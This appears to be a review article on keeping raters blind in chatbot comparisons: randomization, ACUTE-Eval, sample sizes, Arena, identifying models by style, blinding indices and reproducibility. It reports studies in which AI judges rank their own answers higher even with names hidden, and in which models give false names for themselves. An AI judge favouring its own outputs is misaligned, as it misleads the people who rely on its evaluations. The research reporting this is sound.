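Software should assign the models at random, so that nobody can work out from the schedule which model a participant has. Both models should also run on the same days. Smith and colleagues found that scores for single chatbots depended heavily on the day, perhaps because different crowdworkers were online, so they tested all four models at once. If a company tested its old model in March and its new one in April, it could mistake a change in crowdworkers for an improvement in the model.

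Both bots need the same window, the same font and a neutral name such as "Model A". Reply speed is easier to overlook. If one model answers in two seconds and the other takes nine, a participant who knows which company's models are slow can probably guess which is which. The software can hold the quicker reply until the slower one is ready and then show both, but this makes everyone wait for the slower model and removes speed, which real users care about, from the comparison. The wait before a chat can also be a clue. Fadaei and colleagues put participants in a lobby for a random three to six seconds before each conversation, so participants couldn't learn anything about their partner from the length of the wait.

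If separate raters will read the transcripts, someone has to search both sides of each conversation for the names of the models and their makers, since a person's greeting such as "Hi Meena!" can identify the model. Replacing each name with "[name removed]" can create a new cue if the phrase appears mostly in one model's conversations. Giving both bots the same invented name avoids this.

Showing the two models' replies in random left-right order also helps keep raters blind. A rater who always sees the new model on the right may notice that the right-hand replies share a style and guess why. Position can also affect ratings directly. In a 2023 Amazon study, *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, Liu, Lange and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of replies in random order. The crowdworkers approved the first reply 55% of the time and the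 second 49% (some could approve both). Liu and colleagues advise looking for larger differences to be safe. With random order, though, each model gets the better position about half the time, so the advantage should roughly cancel out.

Attention checks remove raters who aren't reading, whose random choices pull every result towards a tie, but they don't remove cues. If a fifth of raters choose at random, a true preference of 60% shows up as 58%. Su and colleagues hid three questions with clear answers among the real ones and discarded the work of anyone who missed one, which excluded four of the 64 raters. Checks can add bias if the "right" answer is a matter of taste, or if staff choose whom to exclude after seeing the results.

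Fixing the analysis plan in advance deals with that second problem by keeping the results from influencing the experimenter's decisions. The plan states the main question, the number of participants, the rules for excluding people and the statistical test. It also prevents the experimenter from stopping as soon as the new model is ahead. When two bots are equally good, testing the results at five evenly spaced points instead of once raises the chance of a false win from 5% to about 14%.

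A published plan also lets readers see accidents in data collection. For *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), the researchers planned to have 150 people each judge ten pairs of conversations, but one set of ten pairs went to 34 people instead of one. They recruited 33 more participants to complete the design, then kept one of the 34 at random and excluded the rest. Without the plan, readers would have had to trust that the exclusions had nothing to do with the answers.

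### ACUTE-Eval

*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019), the method Facebook used to compare BlenderBot with Meena, combines several of these steps. It is designed for raters who haven't taken part in the conversations. The experimenter collects conversations with two bots and draws one from each collection. The rater sees both in full, side by side, with the bots' messages in two colors and the human partners' in grey. The rater then answers one question by choosing Speaker 1 or Speaker 2, with no option for a tie, and may add a short reason. A binomial test gives the probability of a vote this lopsided if the bots were equal.

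Showing whole conversations lets raters catch faults such as repetition, which a single reply cannot reveal. The grey text reminds raters to ignore the partner, but the partner still influenced what the bot said.

Li and colleagues tested 13 wordings of the question on the same pair of conversations, in which a person was clearly better than a weak bot. They collected about 20 answers to each wording and kept the wordings on which raters agreed most.

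| Quality | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" | 87.5% |
| Interestingness | Supposing that one speaker is interesting and the other boring, "who would you say is more interesting?" | 86.7% |
| Humanness | "Which speaker sounds more human?" | 76.9% |
| Knowledge | Supposing that one speaker knows more and the other is ignorant, "who is more knowledgeable?" | 100% |

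When the team asked which speaker was more boring, agreement was only 69.6%. Raters may find some wordings clearer than others, but with 20 answers per wording, even the gap between 69.6% and 86.7% could be due to chance. The exercise may have been most useful for giving later teams a common set of questions.

As a check, each rater first compares a conversation between two people with one between a person and a weak bot, and the experimenter discards the work of anyone who prefers the bot. Someone clicking at random will still pass half the time. Li and colleagues also dropped raters who never gave a reason for their choices. They allowed each person only a few comparisons, because they had found that results were easier to reproduce when no single rater had much influence, and they showed each pair of conversations at most once.

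They also ran the method with the same bot on both sides, and the votes split close to 50–50. This is an easy way to check whether the screen layout biases votes toward one side. It can't detect a cue specific to one bot, such as its name in a transcript, because the cue then appears on both sides.

Collecting conversations with people is slow, so Li and colleagues tried having each bot talk to itself and using people only as raters. This removes the human partner, who might greet a bot by name or show loyalty to it. Raters ranked six of the seven bots in the same order as they had after conversations with people. The exception was a Hugging Face bot, whose conversations with itself quickly degenerated. A simple baseline bot beat it 74% of the time in self-chat but only 45% when both had talked with people.

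Roller and colleagues therefore used self-chat only to choose between versions of BlenderBot, with about 140 votes per pair, and collected conversations with crowdworkers for the final test. In one of the self-chat comparisons, raters preferred a version with a minimum reply length by 83% to 17%, which led the team to adopt the minimum that later proved so important against Meena.

### Which rating method notices a difference?

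Smith and colleagues compared five evaluation methods in 2022, using chatbots that are now obsolete. In pairwise per-turn rating, a crowdworker chats and, after each message, chooses between replies from two models. The chosen reply becomes part of the conversation. Two other methods are versions of ACUTE-Eval, which uses pairwise per-dialogue rating, one with human partners and one with self-chat. In the two single-model methods, the crowdworker talks to one bot, marks each reply as good or not, and scores the whole conversation from 1 to 5 at the end.

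The team compared a version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters to three closely related models. One had no minimum reply length, one was 30 times smaller, and one was trained only on Reddit, without further training on conversations. The table shows the main version's win rate on the question of which bot people preferred. For the single-model methods, the team calculated how often a randomly drawn result for one bot would beat one for the other.

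| Method | Against no minimum length | Against the smaller model | Against the Reddit-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, per turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Pairwise, per dialogue, human partners | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Pairwise, per dialogue, self-chat | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Single model, per turn | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Single model, per dialogue | 58% | 60% | 71% |

Pairwise methods detected the difference in length much better, probably because a long reply looks longer next to a short one. Per-turn comparison was best at exposing the Reddit-only model, whose replies often made little sense in context. Someone in the middle of a conversation notices at once when a reply ignores what they just said, while someone reading the transcript later may skim past it. When raters were asked which bot sounded more human, the main version got 93% of the wins with the per-turn method but only 54% when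 raters read whole conversations.

Some of that gap comes from how the team counted. The per-turn figures are the share of conversations in which a bot won more turns than its rival, leaving out the first turn. On preference, the main version won 82% of single turns against the Reddit-only model, but it won more turns in 93% of conversations, because a bot that usually wins a turn will nearly always win most of five. The results against the smaller model are all so close to a tie that they are little help in judging which method is best.

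Treating a bigger win as a sign of a better method assumes that the main version really was better, and Liu and colleagues pointed out that an experimenter usually doesn't know this beforehand. A method could also produce bigger wins by exaggerating the difference. If people prefer long replies only when they see a short one alongside, the 77% reflects the side-by-side comparison more than what people would enjoy using.

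Every conversation began with a fixed "Hi!", and in the per-turn results the main version won only about 30% of first turns against the smaller model, apparently because it was less likely to say "Hi" back. In the single-model tests, crowdworkers' final scores matched their opinion of the later replies more closely than their opinion of the earlier ones, so a bot whose replies improve late in the conversation may score too high.

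Liu and colleagues later found a more serious problem with rating one bot at a time. When crowdworkers judged only whether a single reply was appropriate, they approved 94% of the replies from the smallest of four models and between 83% and 87% of those from the other three. In pairwise tests, the smallest model had clearly lost to a larger model with the same training. The team suspects that some crowdworkers simply approved everything. In a pairwise test, such a worker must still choose one of the two, and randomizing the order keeps those choices from favoring either model.

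### One person, several anonymous bots

A crowdworker can also talk to more than two bots at once. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GLM-Dialog*, built a website for comparing their own Chinese chatbot with five other models. A person types a message and all six bots answer. The site hides the bots' names and shuffles the replies, and the person picks one to continue with. Every bot then receives the same history, including the chosen reply. Twenty hired annotators made 10,000 choices and picked the team's own bot most often.

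This design helps with blinding. Every bot gets the same partner and the same messages, so none can benefit from a kinder partner. The order changes at every turn, so unless a bot has a distinctive style, the person cannot grow attached to "the bot on the left" or guess who made it.

On the other hand, no bot has a conversation of its own. If one bot says it loves hiking, the other five have to carry on as if they had said so, and a rater can't tell whether any of them would have contradicted itself. Counting only each rater's favorite also splits votes between similar bots. Suppose 40% of raters prefer bot A's style and 30% each prefer B's and C's. A wins, but if somebody adds a near copy of A, the two may get 20% each and finish behind both B and C. Liu and colleagues tested a version that avoids this by letting raters approve as many replies as they like.

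### How many comparisons are enough?

A study's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Suppose people truly prefer the new chatbot 60% of the time, and the company wants 80% power with a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. If p is the true share, the company needs

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

independent comparisons. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. With p = 0.6, the formula gives (0.98 + 0.412)² / 0.01, or about 194.

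If each rater makes m comparisons and the correlation between that rater's answers is ρ, the company has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

the same factor that applies to conversation partners. With five comparisons each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, so the company needs about 272 comparisons, or 55 raters.

| True preference for the new bot | Independent comparisons | Five per rater, correlation 0.1 |
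|---|---|---|
| 75% | 29 | 41 |
| 60% | 194 | 272 |
| 55% | 783 | About 1,100 |
| 52% | About 4,900 | About 6,900 |

If fewer people each do more comparisons, the evaluation needs more comparisons in total. At 50 comparisons per rater, the same company would need about 1,145 comparisons from 23 people. The 20 annotators in the six-bot study made an average of 500 choices each. If each annotator's choices had a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 choices would be equivalent to about 196 independent ones, though the true correlation could well be lower. Reusing transcripts has a similar effect, because a dull conversation will lose nearly every comparison it appears in.

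Blinding is also more important in large studies. If a study is designed to detect a true win rate of 55%, a label alone can produce a false win by raising the rate to 57%.

Liu and colleagues calculated nearly the same number, 196 turns, but described it as enough to detect a 10-point gap between two models' win rates. It is enough for a 20-point gap, or a split of 60% to 40%. Detecting a 10-point gap, or a split of 55% to 45%, would take 783 turns. They also treated the turns as independent, although all of them came from about 20 conversations. They checked whether a bot that won one turn was more likely to win the next and found no consistent sign of it, but 20 conversations are too few to show how much people's tastes differ.

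### Two studies from 2026

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes one of the largest blind comparisons so far. All three work for Prolific, which recruits research participants, so they have more of a stake in the method than in any one model. They paid 23,404 people in Britain and the United States £9 an hour to compare 28 models, two at a time.

Participants saw two chat windows labelled "Model A" and "Model B" and chose their own topic. Each message went to both models, which removes differences in how people treat the two bots. After at least three exchanges, participants chose a winner or a tie on each of five questions. An AI model checked for one-word messages and other signs of low effort, and warned people as they typed. Fewer than 1.6% of participants were removed for getting three warnings. People who returned for another round got a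 new pair of models at random.

Petrova and colleagues chose a shared message box because separate conversations would soon diverge. But each follow-up then has to suit both replies. If one reply is a question about the number of guests and the other is a suggested menu, any natural follow-up fits only one of them.

They also deliberately left one cue in place by showing replies as the models produced them, which let participants see which model was faster. Speed is part of using a chatbot, but it also depends on the servers, and a participant may recognise a model by it. They don't say in their description of the interface how the software decided which model would be A.

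Even with so many participants, each of the 378 possible pairs of models got only about 63 comparisons on average, enough to detect a preference of about 68% reliably but not one of 60%. The ranking therefore depends on a statistical model that combines all the pairs. It gives each chatbot a strength and predicts that A will beat B with probability

e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν),

where η is the difference in strength, adjusted for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, and ν sets how common ties are. With ν = 0.22 and η = 0.2, A wins 54% of comparisons, B wins 36% and 10% are ties, so A takes about 60% of the decided votes. The method put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28.

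The number of usable votes depended heavily on the question. Only 10% of participants chose a tie for the overall winner, but 65% did for trust, ethics and safety. Most chats probably never included anything that would test a model's ethics. To collect 194 decided votes, a company would need about 216 comparisons on the overall question and about 555 on trust.

Rankings also varied with the raters' age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Some of that movement is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons over 55, and a study that recruited mostly young people would have missed this.

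Blinding was harder in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) because some of the chat partners were people. In four preregistered experiments, participants chatted with either an AI or a human persuader without knowing which. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so the human persuaders could not pass off AI text as their own. Human persuaders were online at the same time as the AI, ready to be matched with participants live.

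The researchers could not make the waiting times equal, since a participant assigned to a human had to wait until one was free. They checked whether the longer wait changed the AI's advantage and found that it did not. This is a reasonable fallback when a cue can't be removed, but it doesn't show that participants failed to notice the wait. The researchers also chose not to ask participants whether they had been talking to a human or an AI, because most had several conversations and the question would have started them looking for clues in the next one.

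## Can raters recognise a model when its name is hidden?

Software can usually tell which of the big AI companies' models wrote a reply, even with the name removed. People seem to be much worse at this, though few studies have tested them. Even so, if a minority of raters recognise a model and favour it, they can turn a tie into a win, and collecting more ratings only makes the false win look more certain. AI judges also tend to favour their own model's answers, whether or not they can see its name.

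### What gives a model away

The most obvious way for a chatbot to reveal its identity is to give its name, but the name isn't always right. *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, a 2026 survey, used Claude to send 32 short prompts, such as "What is your name?" and "hi", to 102 models in English and Chinese. Thirty-eight of the models gave another model's name at least once. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 replied to "hi" by introducing itself as Claude. In Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered one question by calling itself ChatGPT and another by naming DeepSeek as its developer.

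The survey probably overstates how often raters would see a wrong name. Most of its prompts asked about identity, and the count includes the models' written reasoning, which users may never see. The models also ran without the system prompts that usually give a chatbot its name. A wrong name may still influence raters as the false labels did in the experiments on people. For example, a rater who admires Claude may think better of Kimi after reading that it is Claude.

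A company's house style is harder to remove from a model's text than the model's name. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had leading AI models work out who had written stories, news articles and opinion pieces, and explain their answers. In their explanations, the models associated different writing habits with each of the three biggest companies.

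| Model family | Habits the explanations mention |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Hedged claims, aphorisms, curly quotation marks, no comma before the last item in a list |
| Anthropic's Claude | Charity towards opposing views, dry wit, quiet endings, spaces around dashes |
| Google's Gemini | Stacked adjectives, clichés, invented sources and quotes in news articles, a mix of curly and straight quotation marks |

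These are the reasons the AI models gave, and other features of the text may have driven their answers.

Reply speed, formatting and refusals can also help raters recognise a model. For example, a model may favour bullet points and bold type, or decline requests with a familiar phrase. Researchers have measured the effect of formatting, but they don't seem to have measured how well raters can identify a model from speed or refusals alone.

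### How often do people and software get it right?

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It correctly identified which chatbot wrote a new reply 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Changing the format, length or wording of the replies made surprisingly little difference to accuracy. A similar classifier got 96.3% right among four smaller models whose weights anyone can download. It still got 91.4% right when the team told those models to write in plain text, and 93.0% when they were limited to a paragraph of 100 words. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another AI model had reworded or translated the replies. Stripping out headings and bullet points removes the cues a person is most likely to notice, but leaves many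 others.

Raters don't study 10,000 labelled replies before they start rating. With ten training examples, accuracy on the four smaller models was 40%, compared with 25% for guessing. An employee who reads one model's replies all day has had much more practice than a crowdworker, so blinding is probably least effective for the insiders who most need it.

Desai and colleagues tested whether AI models could name the company behind a text without special training or a list of candidates. The models read one text at a time, each written by one of 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so for only 59%. For texts from the other eight companies, no model was right more than 35% of the time.

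Naming the exact version was much harder. Fable 5.2 did so for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same company instead. A rater who compares a company's new model with its old one side by side only has to tell them apart and guess which is newer, though the two may share most of their style, which would make this harder. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, a classifier comparing two sizes of the same Qwen model was right 63% to 86% of the time.

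The most relevant figure for people comes from a Carnegie Mellon University news item about the same research. *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* reports that the researchers themselves were right only 60% to 70% of the time when they tried to tell just two models apart. They were a handful of language model specialists judging models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about crowdworkers.

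Most other studies of people test whether they can tell AI text from human text, and the results vary widely. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish AI-written news from human-written news. But the three doctors in the study by Krichevsky and colleagues identified ChatGPT's answers almost perfectly, probably helped by seeing each one next to an answer from a service they knew.

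People can also be wrong about which model they are using. In March 2026, an unnamed model called Hunter Alpha appeared on a platform for developers, and many people suspected that it was DeepSeek's next release. Baptista (2026) reported in *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* that it came from the phone maker Xiaomi. The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* adds that a former DeepSeek researcher ran the team behind it. The three strongest AI detectors tested by Desai and colleagues made a similar mistake, attributing at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. That would fit Anthropic's report that Moonshot had trained models on Claude's output.

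A conversation partner is better placed to identify a model than someone who only reads the transcript, because the partner chooses the questions. In *Forty Questions* (2026), a program compared models' one-word answers with a set of known profiles. In a blinded test, it identified all ten models with 93 to 96 questions each, and eight of the ten with the best 20 questions. One-word answers have almost no style, so the program must have relied on their content. People chatting about everyday topics won't question a model this systematically, but a curious partner could learn a lot from a favorite test question.

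Recognising a model doesn't necessarily change how a person rates it. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), users and therapists distinguished a therapist's answers from an AI's at well above chance, but their ability to do this did not significantly predict their ratings. As with many of the label experiments, this suggests that any effect is small but doesn't rule one out.

### An expert comparison that left the style in

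OpenAI faced this problem with GDPval, a test built from real professional work in 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). People from each occupation compared unlabelled work by AI models and by a human expert, taking over an hour per comparison on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the human expert's or better.

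The team removed model names from the filenames but did not edit the work. In a footnote, the team acknowledges that graders could still have recognised which model produced some of it. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Leaving the style in was reasonable because the graders were supposed to consider layout and appearance, and Claude did especially well on these. Putting everything into one plain format would have hidden the models better but removed part of what a client pays for. However, the team could have removed the word "Grok" without that drawback.

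It is hard to tell whether recognition affected the results. OpenAI ran the study and a competitor's model won, so any recognition evidently didn't make the sponsor's model win. But the main comparison was between AI and human work, and a grader could notice that a document was AI-written without knowing which model wrote it. If graders marked documents down for seeming AI-written, the 47.6% is too low. The penalty may also have differed between models if some used more em dashes, which many people regard as a sign of AI writing.

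### How Arena hides names

The best-known blind comparison of chatbots is Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the site's early months, when about 90,000 people cast 240,000 votes. The site discarded conversations that contained the name of a model or company, such as "Claude" or "OpenAI". This excludes conversations in which a model names itself, rightly or wrongly, but not votes from people who recognise a model without naming it in the conversation.

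According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names immediately after each vote, and votes cast after the names appear don't affect the rankings. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare in a separate "Side by Side" mode. The site collects those votes for research but leaves them out of the rankings. Companies can test unreleased models under codenames.

Arena therefore has both anonymous and named votes, but there seems to be no published comparison of the two. A comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because people who choose to compare GPT with Claude probably have opinions about both already, and may ask different questions from people who get two models at random. A better test would be to show the names before the vote in a random 1% of anonymous battles, and leave those votes out of the rankings. Any difference in a model's win rate between these battles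 and the rest would then come from showing the names. Research on label effects mostly lacks experiments like this, with real model names and human raters.

In 2025, during an argument over whether GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o, a developer built a website where the public could vote between the two models' unlabelled replies. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes the early results as split. Those results came from users who chose to post their scores on social media, so they can't show what most people preferred.

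Hiding names also doesn't prevent careless voting. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that a model could move by up to five places when 10% of votes were poor quality. They took 55,000 real Arena votes covering 64 models, replaced a share of them with random votes, and tracked the ranks of three models. With 10% random votes, one model rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st.

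A change of five places is probably less serious than it sounds. Random votes don't favor any particular model, and here they moved one up and another down, most likely because many models in the lower half had nearly equal scores and small changes were enough to reorder them. The simulation shows that a model's exact rank can be fragile. It doesn't show that 10% of Arena's voters are careless, and Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true share.

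Deliberate voting for a chosen model is more damaging because all the votes favour the same model. When such votes made up 10% of the data in the simulation, all three models rose by at least four places. The simulation mostly left out Arena's checks against automated and unusual voting. But anonymity only protects a ranking from people with a motive to influence it if they can't recognise the model.

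### What partial blinding does to a score

Suppose two models are equally good, and 30% of voters recognise one of them. Of those voters, 70% choose it, while everyone else splits evenly. (The numbers are invented.) The recognised model wins

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.56,

or 56% of votes. Leaderboards often express such results in Elo points, a scale borrowed from chess. If w is the share of votes a model wins, its lead is

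400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w)),

which comes to about 42 points here. Arena now calculates its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same curve.

As with any bias, collecting more votes narrows the interval around the false lead but doesn't remove the lead. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard. If all 1,000 were between these two models, the 95% interval for the false lead would run from about 20 to 64 points. With 100,000 votes, it would run from about 40 to 44.

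The size of the error depends on how many voters recognise the model and how strongly they act on it. If r is the share who recognise it and s is the share of those who choose it,

**w = 0.5 + r × (s − 0.5)**

The 70% in the example is a strong reaction. In the experiments on people, a typical label would turn a tie into a win of about 57% to 43%.

| Voters who recognise the model | Lead if 57% of them choose it | Lead if 70% of them choose it |
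|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 14 points |
| 30% | 15 points | 42 points |
| 100% | 49 points | 147 points |

Recognition can also lower a score. If the voters who recognise a model dislike its maker and only 30% of them choose it, its score falls by 42 points. When voters recognise both models and have opposite loyalties, the effects can cancel out.

Wrong guesses also weaken the effect. If everyone guesses which model is which and 65% are right, the 35% who are wrong cancel out an equal number who are right, leaving a net 30%, as in the example. The researchers who tried to tell two models apart by eye were right 60% to 70% of the time, so a net 30% is plausible for people with their experience. But raters who are only guessing will probably act on their guess less than raters who are sure.

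### How to test whether blinding held

An experimenter can ask raters which model they think they judged. Medical researchers summarise such guesses with Bang's index, the share of people who guessed right minus the share who guessed wrong. People who answer "don't know" count in the total but not as right or wrong. The index is 1 if everyone guesses right, 0 if right and wrong guesses are equal in number, and −1 if everyone guesses wrong.

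Each group has a separate index. In an invented example, 100 raters read a conversation with Gemini and another 100 read one with Claude.

| Rater's guess | Read Gemini | Read Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 50 | 25 |
| Claude | 20 | 45 |
| Don't know | 30 | 30 |
| **Bang's index** | **0.30** | **0.20** |

Whether this blinding failed depends on the threshold used. *A randomized controlled trial to assess the effectiveness and safety of acupuncture* treats an index of 0.2 or more as a sign that participants knew their treatment. *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, a pilot trial of chiropractic treatment, accepts an index of up to 0.30. That limit seems too high for chatbots, because 0.30 corresponds to the net 30% in the example above, which gave one of two equal models a lead of 42 points. With 100 raters in a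 group, the index is also uncertain by about 0.15 either way.

Bang's index can mislead when most people in both groups make the same guess. In the acupuncture trial, it was 0.96 for patients who had real acupuncture and −0.59 for those who had a sham version, mainly because most people in both groups thought theirs was real. The same could easily happen with a famous chatbot. If 80 of 100 people who read ChatGPT's answers guess "ChatGPT", and so do 78 of 100 who read its rival's, the indices are 0.60 and −0.56. These raters can hardly tell the two chatbots apart, but the 0.60 taken alone would suggest that blinding had failed.

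Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, suggest comparing the groups instead. Their index is the share of one group that guesses "ChatGPT" minus the share of the other group that does, which here is 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02. It also equals the average of the two Bang indices if "don't know" answers are split equally between the two guesses. That average is about 0.19 for the acupuncture trial, so the patients may have had some idea which treatment they were getting, even though the trial's team considered the blinding effective.

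Petroff and colleagues would also drop the "don't know" option, because its use depends heavily on how staff ask the question. In one heart trial, 29% of patients chose it at one site and 72% at another. Without it, a rater with no idea can pick at random, although some may leave the question blank.

Asking raters to guess the model can cause problems whether the question comes before or after the ratings. If it comes before, raters will start looking for clues. If it comes after, a rater who liked a reply may guess that it came from a favorite company or from the newer model. When the newer model really is better, a guess based on quality will be right even if the blinding worked. Asking which company made the model, rather than which model is newer, avoids part of this problem. The experimenter could also have a separate group of similar people guess without rating, which would leave the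 ratings undisturbed, and ask them what gave the model away.

### Do AI judges escape the problem?

The name attached to a text can change the score an AI judge gives it. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each wrote blog posts on ten topics, then judged all 30 posts without labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels. The label "Claude" tended to raise scores and "Gemini" tended to lower them. Claude gave its own posts 60% of its votes for best post when they had their true label, but only 18% when they were labelled as Gemini's.

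False labels moved votes by up to 50 percentage points, but moved ratings of qualities such as coherence by at most 12 points. As with people, a forced choice seems to magnify a small preference. The study covered only ten topics and three models, so the largest swings may be partly due to chance, and the models are now old.

*Structured but Fragile* (2026) found no such effect. Four AI judges scored plans for defending computer networks, and the researchers swapped the model names attached to them. When a judge saw its own name on a plan, its score changed by an average of 0.0 across 108 comparisons. The plans had a fixed structure, which may have left less room for opinion than a blog post does.

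Hiding the names doesn't make an AI judge impartial, however. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. The same eight models then ranked all the answers to each question without names and in random order. For each answer, the team calculated

**self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model's own judge**

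If the other judges put an answer fifth on average and its own model puts it third, the self-preference is 2 positions. Because all the judges rank the same answer, writing better answers doesn't count as self-preference. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 positions, and a small Qwen model had the smallest, at 0.32.

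The team repeated the test with names visible on 200 of the questions. Self-preference on those questions had been 1.240 positions with the names hidden, and showing them reduced it by 0.094. The drop is statistically significant but amounts to only about 8% of the bias. It isn't clear why names would reduce favoritism. Perhaps a judge that sees its own name compensates, as Orne suspected of people who notice what an experimenter wants. Earlier work cited in *UDA* (2025) found that real names lowered self-preference in some models and raised it in smaller ones.

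The judges might have recognised their own writing. Their prompt included an instruction not to infer who had written an answer, and *WorkFactory* (2026) uses a similar instruction for its AI judge, but an instruction to ignore a clue doesn't remove it. Alternatively, the judges may have ranked their own answers highly without recognising them, because they prefer the kind of answer they would write. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and better blinding won't help if the second is correct.

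The study also does not establish whose ranking was right. It compares each judge with seven other AI models, and the team had not finished its blinded review by physicians. The other judges could share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, which generally ranked about 1.3 places higher for each doubling in length.

Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several model families. A stricter rule would exclude any judge related to a model under test, since judges favored answers from other models in their family about as much as their own answers. For example, Google's and Alibaba's models could judge a comparison between OpenAI's and Anthropic's. This rule may not be enough to prevent bias if one company has trained its model on another's output. A judge built on Kimi K3, whose writing the best detectors mistake for Claude's, might also share some of Claude's preferences.

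## What lets another team check the result?

Readers of a published evaluation can't watch the raters, so they have to take the researchers' word that the raters were blind. Another team can check the result by redoing the statistics if it has the individual ratings, or by hiring new raters to score the transcripts if it has those. If it also has the model and the instructions, it can run the whole study again. Few published evaluations of language systems come with enough material for that. When teams have repeated an evaluation, the results have ranged from nearly identical to contradictory.

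### What to publish

Google published Meena's conversations but not the model, and most teams publish less than others need to check a chatbot evaluation. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), Mei, Hsu and colleagues read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer AI-written texts, such as summaries and conversations. They looked for 20 details that help others understand or repeat an evaluation. The last column below gives their figure for each item they counted.

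| What to publish | What another team can't do without it | Papers reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, settings and lasting access | Test the same chatbot | Not counted |
| Prompts or fixed contexts | See whether the topics suited one bot | Not counted |
| Instructions and question wording | See whether the wording hinted at an answer | 52% |
| Interface, as a picture or code | Look for identity leaks on the screen | 28% |
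| Where the raters came from | Recruit similar people, or notice a tie to the developer | 35% |
| Raters' pay | Offer the same incentive | 29% |
| Rules on who could take part | Recruit by the same rules | 14% |
| Steps for removing bad data | See whether the exclusions helped one model | 6% |
| All transcripts and individual ratings | Find names left in the text, hire new raters, redo the statistics | Not counted |

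Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information at all, so these percentages overstate how fully the papers reported each detail. Even so, more than half of the papers reported seven or fewer of the 20 details, and none reported all of them. The 6% is harder to interpret because a team that removed no data may have had nothing to report.

Even careful teams make reporting mistakes. Mei and colleagues offer other researchers a sample paragraph describing their own study. It gives their readers' agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, but their methods section gives it as 81%.

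Access to the model is the hardest item to guarantee. A company can change or retire a hosted chatbot, and then nobody can repeat the test, even if the paper gives the version number. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem. For other models, the transcripts may be the only record left, so before the study starts, researchers should ask conversation partners for permission to publish them.

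### What happened when other teams tried

ReproHum is a project involving laboratories in several countries that aims to learn what makes human evaluations of language systems repeatable. Its organizers first excluded studies that needed specialists such as doctors or would have cost more than about $2,000 in rater payments, which left 116 papers from 2018 to 2022. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) reports that a new team could have repeated fewer than 5% of these using only public information.

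Belz and colleagues wrote to the researchers behind all 116 papers and got replies for 39%. Many of those who replied no longer had the files, usually because they had been graduate students and had since moved on. Some company researchers couldn't share material for business reasons. Belz and colleagues got all the details they wanted for only 15 papers, or 13%.

They chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five. Some of the published scores were wrong, making systems look better or worse than they were. One team tried to randomize the order of the items but did it incorrectly. Another gave attention checks to only some participants, and barred those who failed from further work but kept the work they had already done. Readers of the papers would have been unlikely to notice most of these flaws.

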